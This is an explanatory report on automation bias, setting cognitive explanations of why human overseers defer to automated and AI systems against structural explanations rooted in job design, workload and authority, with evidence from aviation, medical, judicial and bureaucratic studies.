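# Cognitive and structural explanations of automation bias: how to tell them apart and design oversight accordingly

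## Automation bias and its two explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking other available evidence. The classic definition comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who in the 1990s had pilots of aircraft with screen-based cockpits fly test scenarios. They described the errors that occur when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as reading the computer's message and skipping the engine instruments because the message is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the same bias in people who use AI for medical diagnosis and other decisions.

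Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor enters a prescription that is dangerous for the patient and signs it because the software raises no alert.

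Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in one experiment. They gave 120 senior medical students nine patient cases each, and every case included one medicine that the patient should not have had. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. In a third set of cases, the researchers made the software fail so that it raised no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false one about a safe medicine. Students then missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of cases and withheld the safe one in 64%. They had a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers had told them to check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong. Few of the students were trained on such systems and no real patient was at risk, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a hospital ward,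 though the direction of the effect is much harder to doubt.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that contrary evidence is "available", in the sense the definition requires, only if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise it with proper mental effort and without an unreasonable burden. On their view, a person who errs under an unreasonable workload has made a different kind of mistake, even if the result on screen is the same. This report uses the broader term "deference" for adopting the system's choice for any reason, and much deference is not automation bias.

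### What an overseer is for

An overseer is the person whom an organisation assigns to review, approve or stop what a system proposes or does. Examples include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses made with the help of software, and a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this kind of oversight has to be set up deliberately. Somebody has to appoint the overseer, train them and give them a place in the organisation. The overseer's job is to monitor the system and intervene when something goes wrong.

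Institutions rely on overseers largely because they cannot find every fault beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that somebody has to judge an AI agent's conduct while it runs, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might take and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to test long tasks thoroughly. Overseers also judge matters that are not technical faults, such as whether an outcome is fair to an applicant. In addition, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

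A less comfortable reason for requiring a human signature is that it gives everyone somebody to hold responsible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to a process does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

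All these reasons assume that the overseer would catch the system's errors and do something about them. Gaube and colleagues say this requires the understanding to recognise when action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. Either can be missing, and a lack of control is easy to overlook because an organisation chart usually shows the overseer in charge.

In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over which decision is made. A superior with too many matters to examine keeps formal authority but loses real authority, because she rubber-stamps whatever her better-informed subordinates propose.

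### Two explanations, two questions

According to the cognitive explanation, the cause of deference is in the overseer's mind. Overseers accept the answer on the screen to save effort, trust the system more than its record warrants, or misunderstand what it can do. Contrary evidence was available, but they never looked at it or gave it too little weight. Researchers still disagree about which of these causes matters most, and when.

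The structural explanation attributes automation bias to the design of the overseer's job. Whoever built the process decided what the overseer sees, how long each case may take, which buttons work and what happens to a person who disagrees. These choices determine the overseer's action set, meaning the actions that person can take in a given case within the time, tools and permissions available. If accepting the system's output is the only action available, even a careful sceptic will accept it. The overseer's trust in the system matters little, because an employer may require people to follow a system they distrust, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out.

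The cognitive and structural explanations are compatible because they explain different things. The cognitive explanation covers why a particular person accepted a particular piece of advice, while the structural explanation covers why acceptance persists no matter who holds the post.

Evidence on the first question comes from experiments that keep the job the same and observe the people doing it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while they watched its gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong prompts and failed to give a prompt six times when it should have. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were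 correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts.

Only one student followed none of them, while 23% followed all six. Everyone with the aid had the same screen, buttons and instructions, so this difference must come from the students themselves or from luck. Nobody penalised the students for disagreeing with the aid. But the joystick task competed for their attention throughout, so the experiment is not quite a clean test of pure inattention.

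The second question is about the job, not the person doing it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the software's recommendation. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A replacement adviser would have had the same manager and workload. Because this is a description of an institution and not an experiment, it cannot show how much of the advisers' agreement with the software came from pressure and how much from belief in it.

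Both explanations can be true of a single case. Skitka's students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those who had never had an aid. The design choice to provide an aid had changed how closely people watched. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) follows older work on automation in separating the cause from the behaviour. The structural cause is that automation leaves people with the monitoring role, which they perform worst, and the resulting behaviour is called automation bias.

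A larger experiment, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Its 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which the task's designer controls, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI, which they brought to the task.

In other cases only the structural explanation fits, because people defer to a tool without overtrusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think such tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias. Survey answers are self-reports, and a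 judge might prefer to be seen as prudent rather than credulous. Still, any judge in the same court would face the incentive these judges describe.

The rate at which people agree with a tool does not show why they agree. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and left the decision on custody or rehabilitation to officers. The EDPS calls the result a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. That conclusion seems premature, since officers would also have followed the tool frequently if it had usually been right, or if they had expected trouble for disagreeing with it.

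### Why the diagnosis matters

In an invented case, an insurance company uses software to recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim, and a reviewer must accept or override every recommendation. The reviewer has 360 minutes for 60 recommendations. Six of them are wrong, but the screen doesn't show which. Properly checking one recommendation against the documents in the claim file takes 15 minutes. Each override requires a form that takes 20 minutes to complete.

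Suppose the reviewer approves all 60 and the company later discovers the six errors. If a manager concludes that the reviewer trusted the software too much, the obvious remedy is a course on the weaknesses of automated systems. The course might help if the reviewer had stopped opening the files because of habit. But it would not extend the 360 minutes, make the form quicker to complete, or give anyone a permission they lacked. It would also tell the Canadian judges who doubted their tools nothing new.

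Sometimes the penalty for disagreeing with a system is so severe that knowing more about it does not help. Jovchevski and colleagues describe American physicians who work with NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Physicians who prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers" and risk professional sanctions, including, at worst, loss of their licence. Better training in how the score works would not reduce that risk.

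A company can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it reads the six errors as a structural failure, it might abolish the override form and tell reviewers they are free to disagree. This doesn't help a reviewer who never opens the file, because people have to notice an error before they can correct it. Lyell's students could dismiss any alert by entering a reason, and they had instructions to believe the drug reference over the alert whenever the two conflicted. They still withheld the safe medicine in nearly two thirds of the cases with a false alert.

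*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more general reason why one remedy cannot replace the other. It lists four conditions for an effective overseer: they must have an action available that would avert the harm, be in a state to perform it, know that it is needed, and want to take it. An overseer usually needs all four, so more of one does not make up for the lack of another. The insurance company therefore needs to find out which condition its reviewer lacked before it pays for either the course or the new form.

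## The cognitive explanation

Suppose the insurance reviewer approves a claim that the software wrongly recommended. They may never have opened the file, because the software is usually right and reading files takes effort. They may have opened it, noticed a discrepancy and decided that the software was more likely to be right. They may have been on the phone to a customer. Or they may have thought that the software checks for forged invoices, when it only checks that the forms are complete.

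Researchers have studied four mechanisms: people let an automated cue replace an effortful search, overtrust the system, attend to competing tasks, or hold a wrong model of what the system is doing. Only overtrust and a wrong model involve misunderstanding the system. A reviewer who skips the file to save effort, or who is busy on the phone, may know exactly how often the software fails.

### Automated cues in place of a search

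Mosier and Skitka start from the idea in social psychology that people are "cognitive misers" who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. People can rely on a computer's message instead of searching for evidence themselves, even if they don't think computers are wiser than they are. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that Skitka's group attributed automation bias to limits on how people process information, and denied that it came from any particular belief in the authority of machines. If that is right, errors should become more common as contrary evidence gets harder to access, and should mostly disappear when someone shows people that evidence.

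The engine-fire simulation was an early sign of this. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews using a paper checklist with crews using two kinds of electronic checklist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the 75% who shut down an engine had "auto-sensing equipment", which reads the state of the aircraft for the crew. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that checklists of this kind discourage crews from gathering information, and that carrying out the steps from memory does too. The problem may therefore lie with any procedure that lets people act without looking, computerised or not. The result doesn't show whether the crews who erred had skipped the other indicators or had read and discounted them.

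In later trials by Skitka and her colleagues, the cockpit's alerting display showed a false engine-fire message. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut an engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that leaving the engine running would be safer without other signs. Since they evidently knew the rule, ignorance is an unlikely cause of the shutdowns.

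In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues experimentally raised the demands for accountability on some pilots to make them more careful, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that errors come from not checking other cues, but the researchers found the pattern only by grouping the pilots afterwards, so conscientious pilots might simply both feel more accountable and check more.

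To find out whether people skip contrary evidence or discount it, Skitka gave participants the evidence so that they didn't have to search for it. Across three studies, 200 students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station. In the aircraft version, which Skitka modelled on the 1992 simulation, the computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students then made a series of choices in which the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, so a group with no preference would average zero.

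The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the power station. In the aircraft study, most students went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people usually make commission errors because they fail to check, and that they do not discount other sources merely because a computer disagrees. That seems a fair reading of the averages, but these students did not have to fly an aircraft, and they had exact reliability figures, which few overseers have for their systems.

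The car and power-station studies also suggest a rival explanation for commission errors, which is that people prefer acting to waiting. When only one source called for action, students tended to follow it, whichever source it was. In the power-station study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges indicated a shutdown. The aid in Skitka's flight task consistently recommended action, so some errors that looked like deference to a computer may have come from this preference.

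Skitka also repeated the flight task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as individuals, even though both members were told to monitor the instruments. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no effect either.

### Too much trust

People can overtrust a system before they have any experience with it. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant at the same decision task.

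A person who overtrusts a system may follow it even when contrary evidence is in full view, because they think the evidence is less reliable than the system. Making the evidence easier to reach should therefore help them little. If overtrust is the cause, people with a higher opinion of the system should also make more commission errors.

Skitka's flight experiments support this only in part. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed the aid improved their accuracy, or that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map. But they answered these questions after the task, and those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. The students also gave low estimates of the aid's accuracy, which is the opposite of overtrust.

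In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that the belief that computers make better decisions than people only weakly predicted commission errors. In earlier work by Skitka's group, the same belief had strongly predicted whether participants would comply with a computer that contradicted the available information. Jovchevski and colleagues report the group's explanation that participants in the earlier work could easily see all the relevant data, so they had little to do except decide which source to believe. When information was harder to obtain, vigilance and effort mattered far more than beliefs about computers.

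This may also explain why the students in the aircraft scenarios clustered on either side of zero, with one group favouring the computer and another the gauges. Once nobody had to search, people differed only in which source they favoured, and the two groups' preferences cancelled out in the average.

Some people trust software too little. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) documented "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. An organisation that assumes its overseers trust the software too much could easily be wrong about half of them.

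### Attention on other tasks

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) emphasises attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. Researchers call the result automation complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey define as poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control.

The evidence goes back to Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation switched between high and low reliability. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected the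 failures efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant. This fits the attention account, which predicts that errors increase with competing work and disappear without it.

But they don't always disappear. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people with only one task, including those who interpret heart traces or look for cancer on medical images. Competing tasks cannot be the whole cause in such jobs.

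Skitka's data also give reason to doubt that the students with the aid moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. If they had, they should have steered better than the students without the aid, but they did not steer significantly better, and they found the work just as hard. A study with 80 students could have missed a small shift of attention, but the results give little evidence of a large one.

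Attention and trust are also difficult to separate, since people stop watching things they trust. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves describe both complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust". Reducing the overseer's other work might help distinguish the two. A person whose only problem was distraction should start catching errors, while one who overtrusts the system might spend the extra time on something else.

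### A wrong model of the system

Even attentive, diligent and suitably sceptical people can also be mistaken about what the system is doing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits in the 1990s as mode confusion. A mode is a setting that changes what a control or number means. A pilot who loses track of the current mode may give an instruction that the aircraft carries out perfectly, but with a result the pilot did not intend.

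In 1992, for example, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg probably wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same two digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times as fast as they intended, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

Skitka lists mode errors and automation bias as separate problems with automated aids, but they can look identical from the outside because in both cases a person lets the system carry on when they should have stopped it. Someone who misunderstands what the system does will make errors of a particular kind. An insurance reviewer who wrongly thinks the software looks for forged invoices will miss forgeries and may catch everything else. If asked about a missed forgery, the reviewer can give a sincere and specific reason for not checking. Giving the reviewer more time will not help if they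 see no reason to use it on invoices.

A wrong mental model may not belong entirely to the person who holds it. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two approaches to cases where automation does something its users did not expect. One compares an individual's thinking with a norm, while the other treats thinking as distributed across the people and equipment that together make sense of a situation. On the distributed view, a display that looks nearly the same in two modes is part of the faulty reasoning.

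### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by how people treat contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting evidence they could readily have checked. In strong automation bias, they pay attention to the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway. Saving effort naturally leads to the weak type, while overtrust can produce the strong type. The weak type is named for how little the person engages with the evidence, and it can do just as much harm as the strong type.

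Jovchevski and colleagues see the difference as mainly moral. A doctor who never looks at the drug reference is negligent, whereas one who reads it, sees that the software is wrong and follows the software anyway is treating the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own simply because it comes from the system.

Their example of the weak type is Lyell's prescribing experiment, where students made commission errors partly because they had looked at less of the information that could have verified the alerts. Their example of the strong type is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases.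 In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, an expert abandoned an initially correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them considerably larger.

These experts may have been acting reasonably. Rosbach's team did not explicitly control for their confidence, and someone unsure of their own estimate may do well to adopt a better one. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few gig workers, and that this applicant has a gig worker's irregular income. Even an unsure officer would be wrong to accept the software's high-risk label just because the software is usually accurate.

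The loan officer's case shows that an unsure person's deference can be unwarranted, but not that the pathologists' deference was, because nothing suggests that they knew of a comparable flaw in the AI. The pathologists made 29 changes for the better and 38 for the worse, so their willingness to switch did slightly more harm than good, but it was far from blind obedience.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence for the strong type. Each participant judged from another player's record how likely that player was to cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among participants who judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

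This appears to conflict with Skitka's scenarios, in which students showed no average preference for the computer. But her students knew exactly how reliable each source was, while the players in the trust game had only a label. People may fall back on a general belief that AI is accurate when they don't know how reliable a particular system is, although neither experiment tested this directly.

Besides not looking and deferring, people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors underweight contrary information or neglect it even after looking at it. So a record that an overseer opened the right document does not show that they understood it and chose to defer.

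### The mammography experiment

These possibilities are also hard to tell apart in one of the best-known medical studies of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

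Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade correctly, though they still misgraded more than half of those cases.

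These figures compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, not the same images read with and without advice, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 on their own. Dividing the 27 radiologists by experience also left small groups, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this literature and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, real AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, so AI tools can evidently be beneficial overall even if they mislead radiologists when they are wrong.

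The experiment is also weak evidence for any one mechanism. The contrary evidence was the image in front of the radiologists. Some may have glanced at it and accepted the suggestion, while others may have studied it, formed a different opinion and then deferred to the suggestion. The less experienced may have lacked the knowledge to see that the suggestion was wrong, and Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do. If a beginner's role does not require that knowledge, the evidence was not "available" in Jovchevski's sense, and the error might not be automation bias.

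Experience does not always protect people either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 study by Mosier's group, in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Expertise helps people recognise a wrong answer once they examine it, but years of working with reliable equipment might lead them to examine answers less.

### The dispute over complacency

Some critics think much of this vocabulary explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that researchers have adopted as if it were scientific. If an investigator says a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed it, the investigator has only renamed the outcome. Dekker and Hollnagel add that such explanations cannot be falsified,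 and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

*Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008) defends the three concepts in its title against Dekker and his co-authors, who had also dismissed them as folk models. It argues that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that each is distinct from how well a person performs. For example, a pilot might have a poor grasp of the situation and still fly without incident. Because the measurements are separate from the outcome, they can fail to predict it, which makes the concepts testable.

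The reply succeeds where someone has taken a separate measurement. Lyell's team recorded how much information the students looked at as well as which errors they made, so the finding that they did not check could have turned out otherwise. The 1993 flight simulation also tested a falsifiable prediction, that people would notice more failures without competing tasks. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies when an investigator infers complacency from the accident, or when a manager infers it from six wrongly approved insurance claims.

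Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Even if investigators know how often a person checked, they cannot say that was too rarely without a standard for how often the person should have checked. Anyone with several displays has to divide their time between them, and even the best way of doing so will miss some events.

In Skitka's flight task, a gauge that moved into the danger zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond. A student who glanced at the gauges once every 20 seconds would catch only about half of these events. But if the steering needed nearly constant attention and the aid reported almost every event correctly, glancing more often might have lowered the student's overall performance. The student would then have missed about half of the events the aid failed to report, despite dividing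 their attention as well as anyone could.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a standard of this kind to data from an earlier flight simulation. It calculates how efficient different ways of dividing attention are and compares the participants' behaviour with the best one. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, which is consistent with complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency would be expected to make it worse as they grew used to the machine.

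Under Moray and Inagaki's argument, a missed error doesn't show that a person was not careful enough unless someone has worked out what careful monitoring would have looked like in that job. This doesn't excuse every missed error. Lyell's students had a drug reference and instructions to use it, and the time saved by not looking doesn't justify risking a dangerous prescription.

*The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces the problem to the common view that people are components of the systems they work in. An investigator who holds this view will tend to treat a missed error as the failure of one component, and may not ask whether anyone could have done better in that job.

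## The structural explanation

Whether anyone could have done better in an overseer's job depends on which actions were open to a person in that job. In *Desires and Opportunities*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1989) starts with every action a person might conceivably take and applies two filters. The first removes the actions that the person's physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints rule out, leaving the opportunity set. The second determines which of the remaining actions the person carries out, mainly through rational choice or social norms.

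Before an insurance reviewer opens a claim, the company's software and rules have removed most of the actions a person could take on it, perhaps leaving only the choice to accept the recommendation or override it. The reviewer's trust, habits and mental shortcuts can affect only the choice among the options that remain. A structural explanation attributes the reviewer's deference mostly to the limits on those options, while a cognitive explanation attributes it mostly to the reviewer's trust, habits and shortcuts.

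The scheme does not divide the two explanations cleanly, because Elster puts psychological constraints in the first filter. He is also hard to cite in support of structural explanations of behaviour, because he thinks that social institutions arise from the actions of individuals, a view he calls "trivially true". In a later chapter, *Constraints* (2015), he divides what a person could do into opportunities and abilities. This division is useful for oversight because a training course can teach someone how to stop a machine safely, which is an ability, but cannot give them permission to stop it, which is an opportunity.

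### The post and the person who holds it

Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, takes an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final exam is the best and the teacher has only one A to give. Writing an original and thoughtful exam doesn't fully explain her grade, since ten students could have done that and nine of them would still have missed the A.

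Garfinkel argues that an explanation answers a question about why one thing happened rather than another. Comparing Mary's and Bob's exams can explain why she got the A and he did not. But if the class was graded on a curve that allowed only one A, no fact about any student explains why only one person got an A. Questions about overseers divide in the same way. To explain why one reviewer approved a forged claim that a colleague caught, one should compare the two reviewers. If the whole department approves nearly everything, year after year, the explanation should be sought in the conditions under which all the reviewers work.

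Haslanger's account of why such patterns last relies on the difference between a social position and the person who occupies it. She describes a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and equally willing to care for their new baby. They cannot afford childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa gives up her job. Her decision caused this, and Haslanger accepts that it may have been rational and free. But another mother in the same position would tend to decide the same way, even with a different upbringing and personality. An explanation based on Lisa's position is therefore more stable than one based on her particular thoughts. Replacing the person would not change wages or the price of childcare, so the pattern would continue.

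Haslanger also borrows a distinction from Fred Dretske that shows why the two kinds of explanation can both be true. For example, Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stood at that moment. The etiquette that binds her subjects is the structuring cause, which explains why he stood rather than clapped. In oversight, a recommendation on the screen might trigger an approval, while the design of the job explains why recommendations usually trigger approval.

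How similar people in the same post are is an empirical question. A structural explanation could explain why students in Skitka's flight task followed so many wrong prompts on average, but not most of the differences between them.

### Real authority and information

Aghion and Tirole give a precise account of how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look the same until somebody investigates. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. By putting in effort, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely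 their interests agree. If she keeps formal authority, her expected payoff is:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers those in which only the subordinate is informed. She could reject his proposal but has nothing better to replace it with, so she approves it. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she makes the real choice in 20% of cases and approves his choice in 72%. In the other 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens.

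The superior in this model has no cognitive bias. Approving is her best response to what she knows, and she loses little by it if α is close to 1. Anything that keeps her from investigating moves real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole mention having too many matters to handle, urgent decisions, and rules that require several superiors to agree before any of them can intervene.

They also argue that some loss of control can be worth having. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so the best-designed organisations in their model are always, in a sense, overloaded. This defence of overload applies poorly to the oversight of software, which doesn't need encouragement to produce recommendations. The model also contains no data. Its superior can always say no, so it explains why people with a working veto seldom use it but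 does not cover people who lack one.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds the same shift in control in Chinese history. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used eunuchs of the inner court. The eunuchs began as messengers, but over time they gained control over which reports the emperor saw, and they eventually held more power than the chancellor. Niu thinks that AI systems which retrieve, rank and summarise documents now occupy a similar position. An official still signs the decision, but approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so relying on the draft is rational.

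The history shows how this can happen, but not how often. Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This is consistent with Niu's suspicion that such governments absorb failures out of public sight, but it is equally consistent with their having fewer failures.

### From the front desk to the software

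In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior and subordinate both keep their roles. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe what happened in two Dutch agencies when software took over the subordinate's work and then most of the superior's.

Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous discretion in judging each case. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating each step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less to judge. By the early 1980s they were formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept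 the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer made the decision, and officials became involved only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the software's designers, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact rules. A court later rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses, for example. Each rule the designers wrote settled thousands of cases at once, whereas an official who misread the law would have affected only their own cases.

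The other agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. Under the system introduced in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions, and the agency had no way to make them.

*Automated Discretion* (2020), by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, reports that computers by then decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens filed each year. Officials handled the rest, which the software selected using fraud-risk rules. Legal structures had not changed, since ministers and senior managers still had to approve new applications. In some older systems, staff could not delete a wrong decision once it was coded in a database and could only add a note that the code was inaccurate. The software therefore prevented staff from reversing decisions that were legally reversible,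 a limit that the official's job description would not reveal.

Some evidence contradicts the simple version of this explanation. Zouridis and colleagues report research on Dutch inspectors who found ways to protect their discretion from new information systems. Another study they cite, by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), found that front-line staff kept much of their freedom but that IT hid it. People who enter the data can often influence the output. An overseer's real action set may therefore be larger than the interface shows, as well as smaller. Bovens and Zouridis also limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and they did not see the change as entirely a loss.

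### Options that someone else has formed

Ji (2026) makes a stronger argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that authority is often exercised even earlier, when an AI system's designers choose what it will measure. They may use predicted cost as a proxy for a person's need, for example, or a score as a proxy for an applicant's merit. A hospital manager who makes the final choice among patients ranked by predicted cost has already accepted a definition of need, perhaps without noticing.

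Ji focuses mainly on the people such decisions affect, and criticises other work for concentrating on the professional operating the system. But the argument applies to overseers too. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same argument about research laboratories, where whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence and alternatives are presented can shape a decision without the right to give final approval. It treats a human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the decision.

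This goes beyond Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the superior knows which projects exist but not what each is worth. More information would restore her control, but an overseer who perfectly understood every option on the screen would still not know which options were missing. But both papers rely on concepts and earlier literature, and neither measures how often missing options change a decision.

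### Impossible, hidden or costly

People who blame "the structure" for an overseer's deference may be making any of three claims, and these differ a great deal in strength.

The strongest structural claim is that the alternative was impossible. An employee of the Dutch collection agency could not reduce a fine on the grounds that a road sign was missing, whatever they thought of the fine. Trust, attention and character are therefore irrelevant, and a single employee who managed to reduce a fine on those grounds would refute the claim.

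A weaker claim is that the alternative existed but nobody showed it to the overseer. For example, the insurance company's rules might let reviewers ask a claimant for another document, while the screen offers only "accept" and "override". Most reviewers would never ask, but one who learned about the rule in an earlier job might. The explanation therefore depends partly on what reviewers know, and telling them about the rule could change their behaviour even if the screen stayed the same.

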